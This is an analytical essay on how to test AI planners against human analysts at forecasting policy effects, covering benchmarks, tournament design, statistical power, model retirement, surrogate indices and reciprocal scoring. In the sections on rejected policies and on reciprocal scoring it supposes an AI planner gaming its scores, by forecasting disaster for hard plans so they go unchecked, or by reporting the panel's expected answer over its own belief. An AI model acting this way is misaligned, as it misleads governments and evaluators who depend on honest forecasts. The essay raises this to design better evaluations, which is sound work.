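Good Judgment mainly objects that AI systems keep improving while ForecastBench's human scores stay fixed. *Not So Fast*, the company's reply to the parity announcement, adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone in 2024 and rarely updated their forecasts. The company cites experiments in which teams of forecasters consistently beat individuals. It also says that even its smallest projects typically use 16 or more superforecasters per question, about twice as many as ForecastBench had.

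The complaint about working conditions is fair but somewhat overstated, since the superforecasters did discuss one another's reasoning in the second half of the round. The age of the forecasts matters if skilled people have since improved, and they may well have. De Neufville says top forecasters now use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. The dataset questions have also become easier to prepare for, because developers now know the sources and templates, which were new to the superforecasters in 2024.

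FutureEval is the best answer to this objection. Its human forecasts are recent, and in the spring tournament the Pros could discuss each question and had three days to answer it, while the bots had 90 minutes. The two teams still had almost equal scores. Good Judgment's reply in July cited Metaculus's tournaments as evidence that Pros led by a large margin, but that was before Metaculus published its analysis of the spring tournament in September.

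Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a survey participant who raised a related worry, that with so many AI entries, one will eventually pass the superforecasters by luck. Luck could easily explain one narrow lead on market questions. It is less likely to explain why 17 entries are ahead on dataset questions, although entries that answer the same questions can all be lucky together.

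### Adding to the market price

ForecastBench gives each entrant on its main leaderboard the market price from about ten days before the deadline. Some models have relied on this price almost completely. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it received and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) measured how much the entries added to the market. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, which is needed because a few entries would beat the market by chance.

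This comparison is somewhat harsher than it sounds because it uses the price on the day the forecasts were due, while entrants were given a price that was ten days older and less accurate. Even against the older price, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better than someone who copied it.

Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to showing a real advantage over the market. Cassi's average adjusted score was −0.0220 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.0403 to −0.0055), and the superforecasters' was −0.0173 (−0.0354 to −0.0016). Both beat the market when tested without the correction, an approach Dominus considers reasonable because others had already singled out these two entries. But the intervals overlap almost completely, and the superforecasters' score comes from only 57 questions, so Cassi's higher rank on market questions is weak evidence that it is better than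 they are.

Changes in the published index can also be misleading. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although none of their forecasts had changed. Before converting an adjusted score to the index, the Institute adds the average difficulty of all the market questions. That average was higher in August than in April. In August it was 0.0769, so the superforecasters' score became −0.0173 + 0.0769 = 0.0596, which converts to 75.6.

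Using a market price is fair, since the superforecasters had the prices too, and one wrote that a price of 36 per cent seemed about right. A government would also want its forecasters to use the best information available. But nobody runs a busy prediction market on the side effects of a proposed law ten years from now, so an AI planner would usually have to forecast them without a price.

The Institute runs its own basic models on the same questions with and without the market price. By Dominus's calculation, they typically scored 68.1 on the index with the price and 51.5 without it, barely better than always answering 0.5. Copying the price would have given them 70.9. These models had no search tools, so a more advanced system would probably lose less without the price. No one has run the same paired test on outside entries such as Cassi's.

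Good Judgment also points to a *Financial Times* test that compared an AI system's forecasts of US interest rate decisions with those of the market and superforecasters. The AI system did about as well as the market, and its written reasoning cited market-based trackers. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025, for example, they were certain of a rate cut, while market prices implied a probability in the low 90s. The evidence is limited because this was a backtest and the Federal Reserve normally makes only eight such decisions a year. The test still illustrates how an AI system could match the market without being able to tell when the market is wrong.

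### Single systems against crowds

When the Institute posted *How well can large language models predict the future?* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader objected that it favored the humans by comparing one model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters. This objection applies less to the July 2026 result, because Cassi's system combines forecasts from several models.

FutureEval compares a team of ten bots with a team of ten Pros, and its results include individual scores. In spring 2026, the two teams were almost level, but nine of the ten Pros beat every bot. By summer, four Pros still beat every bot, and Pros held six of the top ten places. Combining forecasts therefore seems to have helped the bots more than the Pros. One likely reason is that the Pros could already see one another's forecasts, so taking their median improved less on their individual forecasts.

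A government that buys one AI system may therefore not get the accuracy of the winning team. Adding as many systems as possible won't help either. In summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, far worse than the team of the best ten. Someone has to find out which systems are good before combining them, and that requires scored questions of the relevant kind. Few such questions exist for the ten-year effects of policies.

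### What the questions leave out

ForecastBench includes questions with horizons of up to ten years, but they affect the scores only after they resolve. Dominus counted 57 of the 90 market questions that superforecasters answered in July 2024 as resolved. The other 33 still had no effect on the comparison two years later, and they probably include many of the longest-running questions. In FutureEval's spring tournament, every scored question resolved within about five months. Measuring accuracy over several years requires separate tournaments.

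There is reason to doubt that parity on forecasts a few months ahead would extend to forecasts ten years ahead. De Neufville thinks the main advantage of AI systems is how much research they can do in a short time. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the website of Ethiopia's election board, and for another it checked Vatican newsletters for news of the pope's travel plans. Such research is very useful when existing documents contain most of the answer, but it may help much less when the outcome depends on how people will adapt to a new rule years later.

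Subject experts, who would often be the alternative to an AI planner, also play little part in these tournaments. Bright Line Watch, a group that surveys political scientists about American democracy, has begun to compare experts' forecasts with those of Metaculus users and three AI systems. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) has experts' forecasts for only six main events, and the groups did not all forecast on the same dates. Six events are too few to show who forecasts better, but the same design with more questions would be closer to the comparison a ministry needs.

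The organizers write or select the questions, so the scores also don't measure whether humans or AI systems are better at noticing unexpected side effects. Good Judgment reports that in its own trials, AI systems wrote questions that relied on nonexistent data or had ambiguous rules for deciding the answer. The company gives no figures and does not name the systems. A better test would have people and AI systems each write questions about the same policy, then ask independent judges which questions turned out to matter.

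Most of the questions also aren't about causes. A forecaster could correctly predict an increase in riots in the Philippines from past counts alone, without knowing which policy might prevent them. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) accepts that AI systems now equal or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, but considers their conditional and causal forecasts unproven.

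## Tournaments whose questions take years to resolve

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, has also asked people questions that take years or decades to resolve. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, is the most complete template so far for a long-run contest between AI planners and human analysts. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in fields such as AI, biological risks, climate change and nuclear war.

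### Forecasts for 2024, 2030 and 2100

*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with the Institute's research director about how the tournament worked. All participants estimated the chance of human extinction and other catastrophes by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each also got a random set of 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much the largest AI experiment would cost. Participants first forecast alone, then in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, then in mixed teams. Finally, they saw other teams' forecasts and could revise their own.

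The Institute rewarded both persuasive arguments and accuracy. It set money aside for accuracy bonuses in 2024 and 2030, but a bonus due in 2100 would not motivate participants. So on the extinction questions, it also asked them to predict what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and rewarded them for getting close.

By the end, the experts put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent and the superforecasters put it at 1 per cent. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look harder for evidence that confirms their views when there is less risk of an embarrassing score. If they are right, human analysts may forecast worse ten years ahead partly because nobody will check their answers, and a fair contest with an AI planner should pay them for accuracy at every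 horizon.

### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

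Both groups expected much slower progress in AI than occurred, the superforecasters especially. These are the average probabilities they gave to what happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
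| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

But both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

Educated members of the public did far worse than either group. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving measures. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

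The Institute had also hoped that short-run accuracy would help show whose long-run estimates to trust. But it found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of the risks by 2100, so the early scores gave no reason to prefer the pessimists or the optimists. Short-run skill could still be useful over long horizons, since nobody knows yet which long-run estimates are right.

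A follow-up project looked for more useful early questions. Of its 22 participants, some put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25 per cent and others at about 0.1 per cent. They estimated how much they would change their minds if various events happened by 2030. According to the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, learning the answer to the most useful question would narrow the 25-point gap by only about one percentage point on average.

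Morris, who wrote up the Institute's plans for later tournaments, notes that the experts and superforecasters had made similar forecasts on many short-run questions, so the answers could not show which group was right about the long run. An examiner who wants early evidence about an AI planner should look for questions on which the planner and the analysts disagree because they have different views of the next ten years.

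### A monthly panel of experts

The next large batch of answers from the tournament is due in 2030. Meanwhile, the Forecasting Research Institute has been collecting new forecasts through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025 and plans to continue every month through 2028. *Introducing LEAP* describes a panel of more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

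Many of LEAP's questions concern AI's effects on society in 2030 or 2040. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18 per cent of US working hours in 2030, up from about 4 per cent in late 2024. The median expert also predicted that white-collar employment would grow by 2 per cent by 2030, while extending the trend gives 6.8 per cent. The employment question will be a useful test of whether the experts know something that isn't reflected in the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a later round, which asked about democratic backsliding and losses from cybercrime.

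An examiner could give each month's questions to several AI systems before the Institute publishes the experts' answers. The examiner could then see immediately how closely the systems match the experts, and compare their accuracy fairly once the questions resolve. A close match alone isn't evidence of foresight, because a system could share the experts' mistakes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had again expected too little, though they did better than superforecasters and the public. On such questions, an AI planner that disagreed with the panel might well forecast better.

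LEAP's questions are also mainly about how AI will affect society, rather than how a particular law would. Its forecasters and schedule would suit a test of policy foresight, but the test would need its own questions.

### The same questions at one, three, five and ten years

Suppose a city is considering a charge for driving into its center. Before it decides, an AI planner and a group of analysts receive the same file and forecast five outcomes, such as the number of registered cars and the number of shops in the center. They forecast each outcome for one, three, five and ten years after the decision, once assuming that the city adopts the charge and once assuming that it does not. Each side therefore makes 40 forecasts, and the examiner can eventually score the 20 that match the city's decision.

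Using the same outcomes at every horizon would show how quickly each side's accuracy declines, as in Tetlock's 25-year study.

The examiner should also choose questions that forecasters cannot answer just by extending the current trend. If the trend points to 400,000 registered cars in five years, the question could ask for the probability of more than 400,000. Someone who only extended the trend would have to say about 0.5 and score 0.25. If the question asked about more than 800,000 cars, almost anyone could score well by saying no.

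Both sides should send their forecasts to an outside body before the city decides. The body can publish a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the forecasts later. It should keep the forecasts themselves secret for as long as possible, because officials who read about a harmful side effect may prevent it, and the forecaster would then lose points for a useful warning. But secrecy could also keep officials from preventing serious harm. To reduce that risk, the city could commission ordinary advice separately, and the outside body could arrange in advance to release any forecast of severe harm and drop that question from the scoring.

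The rules for deciding each answer need just as much care. They should name the source of the figures, the date the examiner will read them, and a backup source in case the first disappears. The 2022 tournament's organizers spent about six months on definitions, and their description of an existential catastrophe caused by AI was about three pages long.

Answers to forecasting questions are easy to misreport, as happened with LEAP. In one question, forecasters estimated what share of panelists would say at the end of 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid". The average answer was 23 per cent, which the Forecasting Research Institute first reported as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. A reader of the announcement pointed out that an expected share of votes is not a probability. A forecaster who expects 30 per cent of the panel to choose an option would answer 30, whether 51 or 99 per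 cent sure of that figure. The Institute corrected its wording, but scoring the question in 2030 will still measure how well people predicted a vote rather than the pace of AI progress.

Scoring questions before their deadlines can also distort the results. The median LEAP expert gave a 60 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems. That question could resolve "yes" in any year before the deadline, but it can resolve "no" only after the deadline has passed. An examiner who scores whatever has resolved so far will therefore count too many events that happened, which favors forecasters who expect rapid change. Examiners should score each question only on its due date, even if the answer is already known.

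### How many policies the test needs

The two sides answer the same questions, so the examiner can subtract one side's Brier score from the other's on each question and average the differences. The number of independent questions needed is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

where d is the smallest average difference worth detecting and s is the standard deviation of the differences. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent when the sides are equally good. The 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of size d.

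If s is 0.15, detecting a difference of 0.01 requires 7.84 × 0.0225 / 0.0001, or about 1,760, independent questions. With 38 independent questions, the test would reliably detect only differences of about 0.07 or more. If scores in the 2022 tournament varied this much, either group could have had a modest advantage despite the near-equal result.

Questions about one policy are not independent, however. A planner that wrongly expects drivers to accept the charge will probably be wrong about traffic, cars and shops together. If each policy has m questions, and the differences on any two of them have a correlation of r, the examiner must multiply the number of questions by

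1 + (m − 1) × r

With 20 questions per policy and a correlation of 0.2, this factor is 4.8. The test now needs about 8,470 questions, spread over about 420 policies.

Asking more questions about each policy only slightly reduces the number of policies needed. With 100 questions per policy, the test would still need about 370 policies, and no number of questions could bring that below about 350. The figure of 420 policies is for all four horizons combined. To detect the same difference on the ten-year questions alone, with five per policy, the examiner would need about 640 policies.

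A larger advantage would take far fewer policies to detect. Superforecasters beat the public by 0.025 in ForecastBench's first round, and detecting a difference of that size would take about 70 policies. These totals are probably too low, because a recession or a war would affect hundreds of the policies at once. A short pilot could measure how much the scores vary and how strongly they are correlated.

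No single ministry makes 420 comparable decisions in a few years, so the test would need decisions from many cities, states or countries. Fifty cities that adopt the same driving charge would add less evidence than 50 different policies, because a forecaster who misjudged the charge's effects in one city would probably misjudge them in the others.

### Policies that governments reject

If a government considers ten plans and adopts three, nobody will learn what the other seven would have done. Prediction markets have to refund bets on the effects of those seven, as Alexander notes. The examiner can still score the forecasts that assumed rejection, but those describe life without the policy. A forecaster can therefore make wild claims about a plan that has no chance of adoption without being penalized.

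The problem is worse when the forecasts influence the decision. An AI planner trained to get good scores might learn to predict disaster for any plan whose effects were hard to foresee. The government would reject those plans, so nobody could check the predictions, and the planner's record would contain only the easy cases.

The plans that governments adopt are also not a random sample. Suppose a job subsidy lowers unemployment by one percentage point in any city that introduces it, but only cities with strong economies can afford it. Unemployment in those cities is 4 per cent with the subsidy and would have been 5 per cent without it, while in the other cities it is 8 per cent. A forecaster who predicts 4 per cent if a city adopts the subsidy and 8 per cent if it doesn't will be right in both cases, but anyone who takes the four-point difference as the subsidy's effect will overestimate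 that effect fourfold.

Choosing some policies by lottery would help with both problems. If 60 towns want a program and there is money for 30, the government could draw lots. The two groups of towns would have similar prospects, so later differences between them would show the program's effect, and forecasts of outcomes with and without the program would both resolve. Measuring the effect over ten years would require the losing towns to go without the program for that long, which may be politically impossible. A delay of three or five years is more realistic.

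A government could also choose between two plans by lottery, giving the one it prefers, for example, an 80 per cent chance and the other a 20 per cent chance. The examiner then divides the chosen plan's score by its chance of being chosen, which multiplies the score by 1.25 for the preferred plan and by 5 for the other. On average, each plan counts as much as if the government had tried both, so a planner gains nothing by talking the government out of either plan. The scores become noisier, since a few unlikely choices carry a lot of weight. Few governments would choose a major law by lottery, but they might accept one for small programs or for plans that officials consider about equally good.

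### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

An AI planner also proposes plans, and recommending the one with the highest estimated benefit creates a bias even if its forecasts are right on average. Suppose ten plans would each bring benefits of $100 million, and the planner's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of $20 million. On average, the recommended plan will appear to be worth about $131 million, because the planner has usually overrated it, but the government will get $100 million. Decision analysts call this bias the optimizer's curse.

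The gap grows with the number of plans. In the same example, the best-looking of three plans appears to be worth about $117 million, and the best-looking of 1,000 about $165 million. An AI planner can draft 1,000 plans while human analysts are working on three, so its recommendations could fall further short of their estimated value even if each of its estimates were as accurate as theirs. The gap would be smaller if the 1,000 plans were similar, because the planner would tend to make the same errors about all of them.

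A wide search is still worthwhile when some plans really are better than others. The government just needs to correct the estimates. If true benefits vary around $100 million with a standard deviation of $10 million, the best correction keeps only a fifth of each estimate's distance from $100 million:

10² / (10² + 20²) = 0.2

To correct an estimate from $150 million to $110 million, someone has to know how large the planner's past errors were, and a tournament is one way to measure them.

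But the same bias can distort the tournament's result. If the government adopts the plans that the AI planner rates highest, only the forecasts for those plans can be checked against outcomes, and the planner's will be too optimistic on average. The human analysts' forecasts for the same plans will have less of this bias because they played no part in the choice. The analysts could therefore win simply because the government followed the planner's advice, and the planner would have the advantage if the government followed theirs. The examiner should base the comparison on plans chosen by a lottery or an outside body, and separately report how far each side's own recommendations fell short of their predicted benefits.

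### What forecasting researchers still want to test

Alexander talked to people at the Institute for his November 2026 agenda, which lists conditional forecasts as the first gap. About a year earlier, the Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they did not fully understand the questions. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement. They thought current systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and would not guess whether the systems were better than an average smart person. The Institute is working on a new experiment that should give a better measure within months.

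It is even less clear whether AI systems can forecast what a policy causes. One idea is to ask for many conditional forecasts that also specify background facts, such as whether a recession has begun. Ten yes-or-no facts have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, which is far too many to ask of a person but manageable for an AI system. If the forecast outcome still changes when only the policy differs, the forecast is closer to being causal. It could still be badly wrong if the list leaves out an important fact. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something like this, but he knows of no studies of how well it works.

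The Institute plans to study causal forecasts with Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see what happens with and without a policy. This would remove the problem of rejected policies and could supply thousands of cases without a ten-year wait. However, the game's rules are fixed, and much of what goes wrong with real policies comes from people finding responses that nobody had written into the rules. Alexander's more modest argument for the method is that, even if the real world is harder to forecast than the game, accuracy may drop by a similar amount in both as questions go from ordinary to conditional to causal.

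He also asks whether AI systems can forecast progress in AI itself, which almost any ten-year forecast about jobs or schools must now account for. By his account, top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated this progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year.

Forecasting a technology correctly may not be enough to foresee its effects on society. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) revisits *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario that the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published in 2021. The scenario's technical forecasts held up, including the move from chatbots to AI agents, but its political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly did not. It is only one person's scenario, but it covered five years, longer than any head-to-head test of AI systems and human forecasters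 has run.

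## When models are replaced before the outcomes arrive

A ten-year test begun today would produce results about a model that hardly anyone still used. In November 2026 Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*, reports that Neon also replaced an earlier model, Argon, in the Gemini app. Anyone who relied on the app for forecasts therefore got them from a different model without asking for the change.

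Developers also retire older models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists four Claude models that the company retired between June and November 2026, 12 to 14 months after their version dates. At that pace, the outcome of a ten-year forecast would arrive about nine years after the model's retirement. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice, and once a model is retired, requests to it fail on the platforms Anthropic operates.

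Even when outcomes take only months, they can arrive after the tested model has been replaced. In Vivalt's study of unpublished trial results, GPT-5.5 could be tested on 36 papers. Later knowledge cutoffs left 32 papers for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 and 21 for GPT-6 Astra. By the time Vivalt finished the study on 20 November, newer versions of Astra and Fable held the top two places on Artificial Analysis' index. For effects that take ten years, there would be no results yet to test the newest model on.

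### What a late verdict can still tell

Suppose an AI planner makes forecasts for many policies in 2026, and by 2036 it has clearly beaten the human analysts. The narrowest conclusion is that this particular model, with its fixed set of weights, was the better forecaster. If it also made 20-year forecasts in 2026, its ten-year record would still help a government decide in 2036 how much to trust them, provided its skill did not collapse in the second decade. But the record would be a poor reason to use the old model to forecast the effects of 2036 policies, because the model would have no information about the years in between except what someone gave it to read.

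Fixed weights do not guarantee the same forecasts either. When Vivalt sent identical requests twice, the two sets of forecasts correlated at 0.90 for GPT-5.1 and between 0.96 and 0.99 for the other models. Lowering the reasoning effort and output limit raised the squared errors of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 by about 9 per cent on the papers from May onwards. A verdict therefore applies to a model at particular settings, and developers can withdraw those too. In October 2026, Anthropic removed from the latest version of its programming interface the settings that control how randomly a model picks its words.

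A government might instead conclude that the forecasting procedure works, and use it with a newer model. The procedure includes how the planner gathers documents and combines several answers, and how someone corrects its usual errors. This conclusion assumes that the procedure, rather than the model, made the forecasts accurate. An examiner can test that assumption in 2026 by running several models with and without the procedure. If it helps all of them by a similar amount, it is more likely to help their successors.

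It is unclear how much procedures matter. Two alternative prompts barely changed Vivalt's results, but in the test on 40 famous policies, the prompt affected accuracy more than the choice of model did. Some parts of a procedure will also stop working as models change. Halving every forecast makes sense if 2026 models exaggerate effects twofold, but it would make the forecasts of a later model that doesn't exaggerate too small.

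The examiner can use the errors of an earlier generation of models to estimate a newer model's long-run error. Suppose the 2026 planner has an average error of 0.10 at one year and 0.20 at five years, and a planner from 2030 has an error of 0.06 at one year. If errors grow in the same proportion for both, the newer planner's error at five years should be 0.06 × 0.20 / 0.10 = 0.12. The examiner could make this estimate in 2031, four years before the newer planner's own five-year results arrive.

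The estimate would be too optimistic if newer models improved mainly by finding and reading more documents, since that probably helps most when forecasting outcomes only months away. In Vivalt's study, more capable models tended to make smaller errors, but the study has only six models, and most of the difference in error is between GPT-5.1 and the other five.

Comparing successive models fairly also requires equal forecasting horizons, since a model from 2031 could draw on five years of interim results before forecasting a 2036 outcome. Evaluators should therefore test new models on new policies. They should also recruit a new panel of analysts each time, because human baselines go out of date too, as the dispute over ForecastBench's 2024 superforecasters showed.

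### Keeping old models runnable

Researchers can score old forecasts from an archive, but they need a working copy of the model to ask it questions that nobody thought of at the time. Suppose they discover in 2036 that driving charges moved delivery depots into poorer suburbs. They could give the 2026 model the documents available in 2026 and see whether it lists that effect. By then the preserved model would be a vintage model, far more capable than those researchers now train on old text.

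Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of every model in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic retires models because the cost and complexity of serving them grow roughly in line with their number, and it acknowledges that this restricts research on past models. It hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point but does not promise to. A ten-year test would therefore need a contract that lets the examiner run a named model at a later date, and an outside body that holds a copy in case the company closes.

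Open-weight models avoid much of this risk because anyone can download and keep them. An examiner should include at least one, even if a closed model forecasts better, because the open-weight model is the one most likely to be available in ten years.

Saving a planner's weights may not be enough to run it again later. For *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) wanted to test a forecasting system that other researchers had described earlier that year, but they could not run it because it depended on a Google news service that was no longer available. The archive should also include the planner's software, its standing instructions and a copy of every page it read.

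### Estimating late outcomes from early ones

Preserving a model does not shorten the wait for outcomes. One way to score it earlier is to use surrogate outcomes, early measurements that stand in for a later outcome. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine several surrogates into a single prediction of the later outcome.

The method needs two sets of data. An experiment shows how a program changed people's early outcomes, and older records show how early outcomes relate to the late one. If s stands for a person's early outcomes and x for their background before the program, then

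index(s, x) = average late outcome of people in the older records with the same s and x

estimated long-run effect = average index with the program − average index without it

Suppose the late outcome is yearly earnings after ten years. In the older records, having a job after one year goes with $3,000 more, and each extra $1,000 earned in the first year goes with $400 more. A training program raises employment after one year by 10 percentage points and first-year earnings by $1,500. The estimated long-run effect is

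0.10 × $3,000 + 1.5 × $400 = $900 a year

An examiner could score the planner's and the analysts' ten-year forecasts against this $900 after one year instead of waiting for ten.

Besides a sound experiment, the estimate depends on two main assumptions. Surrogacy means that the program affects the late outcome only through the early outcomes in the index. Comparability means that early and late outcomes are related in the same way in the experiment as in the older records. Surrogacy can fail if the index leaves something out. For example, smaller school classes may raise later earnings through social skills that test scores don't fully capture. Athey and colleagues point out that surrogacy can't be tested until the late outcomes of the people in the experiment are known.

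"The Surrogate Index" tests its method on a California job training program with nine years of results. It sets aside the long-run results from one site, Riverside, and uses data from three other sites to build an index that predicts long-run employment from early results. With six quarters of early data, the index came close to the program's real long-run effect on employment, with a standard error 35 per cent smaller than that of the direct estimate. This is encouraging evidence that the method works for job training, but all four sites ran the same program in the same state.

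*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) reports a much larger test over a much shorter period, comparing the index with the two-month results of 200 experiments at Netflix. When the index supported a change, the two-month results also supported it 79 per cent of the time. The index missed 35 per cent of the changes that the two-month results supported.

An index can even get the direction of an effect wrong. Motivated pupils tend to do well in exams and to earn more later, so old records will link high scores to high earnings. A school that drills its pupils for the exam could raise their scores while teaching them less that is useful at work. The index would then predict higher earnings, although the drilling had lowered them. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate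 Indices* (2024) gives the example of a change that increases people's short-term engagement with a service but makes them less likely to stay.

Effects on a whole society are a more basic problem for the index. The older records in the training example come from a labor market where few people had the training. If the government trains everyone, employers may demand the certificate for jobs that never needed it, and an early job may no longer lead to much higher earnings. If the true effect were then $250 a year, the index would still give $900, because it relies on a relationship between early jobs and later earnings that the policy has changed. The index would also omit any losses to people outside the program.

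If a planner had foreseen the change and forecast $300, while the analysts forecast $850, the analysts would score better early on, but the planner would have the better final score. Scoring with a surrogate index can therefore penalize a forecaster for foreseeing the kind of slow effect that the test is meant to find.

Athey and colleagues recommend building a library that records which early outcomes have matched long-run results across several studies. Until such a library covers a type of policy, an examiner would do better to enter the index as another competitor. The ten-year results would then show which of the planner, the analysts and the index came closest.

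### Scoring forecasters against one another

For forecasts with no early outcomes to check, *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes scoring people on how well they predict other forecasters' answers, as the 2022 tournament did on its extinction questions. The organizer recruits people with strong records, divides them into two groups that can't communicate, and pays each person more the closer their forecast is to the other group's median. If people expect the other group to work hard and look for the truth, their best strategy is to do the same.

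In the first of two studies, about 1,300 online participants predicted outcomes a few weeks ahead, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases. The researchers told one group that prizes would depend on accuracy. They told a second group that prizes would depend on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of superforecasters, a method called reciprocal scoring. A third group could win prizes only by lottery. On a standardized scale where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the reciprocal scoring group and −0.34 for the lottery group. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the reciprocal scoring group did slightly worse than the accuracy group but better than the lottery group.

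The second study is closer to policy analysis. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how 13 policies or combinations of policies would change US deaths from COVID-19. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Later research supported some of the ranking, including the low rank of bans on large gatherings. It gave weaker support to stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters rated the best single policy. However, the order they considered was stricter than most real ones.

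The teams agreed with each other, but their forecasts were too low. Their combined median was 280,000 deaths in 2020, and the country reported almost 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, but about 317,000 people had died by the end of September. A forecaster who had expected 300,000 deaths in 2021 would have been much more accurate but would have received a poor reciprocal score.

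AI planners could exploit this weakness. Karger and colleagues model a forecaster who cares about the truth with weight a and about the prize with weight p. If such a forecaster wants to minimize the weighted sum of squared distances from both, the best answer to give is

(a × own belief + p × expected answer of the other group) / (a + p)

The model assumes that everyone receives unbiased information, so forecasters expect the other group to agree with them and the formula gives their own belief. But an AI planner might put a 0.7 chance on a driving ban increasing the number of cars and expect a human panel to say 0.1. If the panel's expected answer has three times the weight of the planner's own belief (p = 3a), the planner's best answer is 0.25. If its developer trained it only on the reciprocal score, a is zero and its best answer is 0.1.

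Language models are trained on a great deal of expert opinion, so they may be good at predicting a panel's answer without working out what a policy would do. The score would favor the planner that best imitates human consensus. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams as a remedy for private information. If each of 50 people has a 10 per cent chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. Large teams make it more likely that someone finds a document anyone could find, but they don't help with an argument that nobody on the panel would think of.

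Replacing the human panel with copies of one model would not help, since they would tend to share the same mistakes.

Reciprocal scoring is more useful for improving the human analysts' forecasts. It gives them a reason to work hard on questions that will resolve in ten years, or never, such as the effects of a plan the government rejects. The examiner can then compare the planner's forecasts with the panel's and track the outcomes on which they disagree most. Karger and colleagues also present the method as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores.

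### Checking forecasts for contradictions

An examiner can find some errors on the day a forecaster answers, because probabilities have to fit together. If a city adopts a driving charge, the chance that it repeals the charge within ten years cannot be lower than the chance that it does so within five. Suppose a planner gives a 20 per cent chance of repeal in the first five years, and a 25 per cent chance of repeal in the next five if the charge survives that long. The ten-year probability must then be

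0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.40

If the planner gives 0.30 when asked directly, at least one of its three answers is wrong. Paleka and colleagues use ten consistency rules of this kind and measure contradictions by the guaranteed profit a trader could make by betting against the forecasts.

They tested eight models, most with more than one way of prompting, on questions that resolved between May and August 2024. Models that contradicted themselves more tended to have worse Brier scores. For all ten consistency rules together, the correlation was 0.62 or 0.85 on questions from forecasting sites, depending on how they measured contradictions, and 0.49 or 0.66 on questions written from news articles. Under the most informative single rule, the chance of two events both happening must equal the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first. Correlations for that rule ranged from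 0.69 to 0.92.

Other rules were much less informative. On the news questions, models whose probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to nearly 1 were, if anything, slightly less accurate. Some of the overall link also arises because better models are better at most things. Errors on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier scores on the two sets of questions.

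Removing contradictions from forecasts does not necessarily make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a version of GPT-4o-mini that adjusted its answers to fit chosen consistency rules, and it became more consistent on those rules but not reliably more accurate. A forecaster who answers 50 per cent to every question also passes several of the consistency checks.

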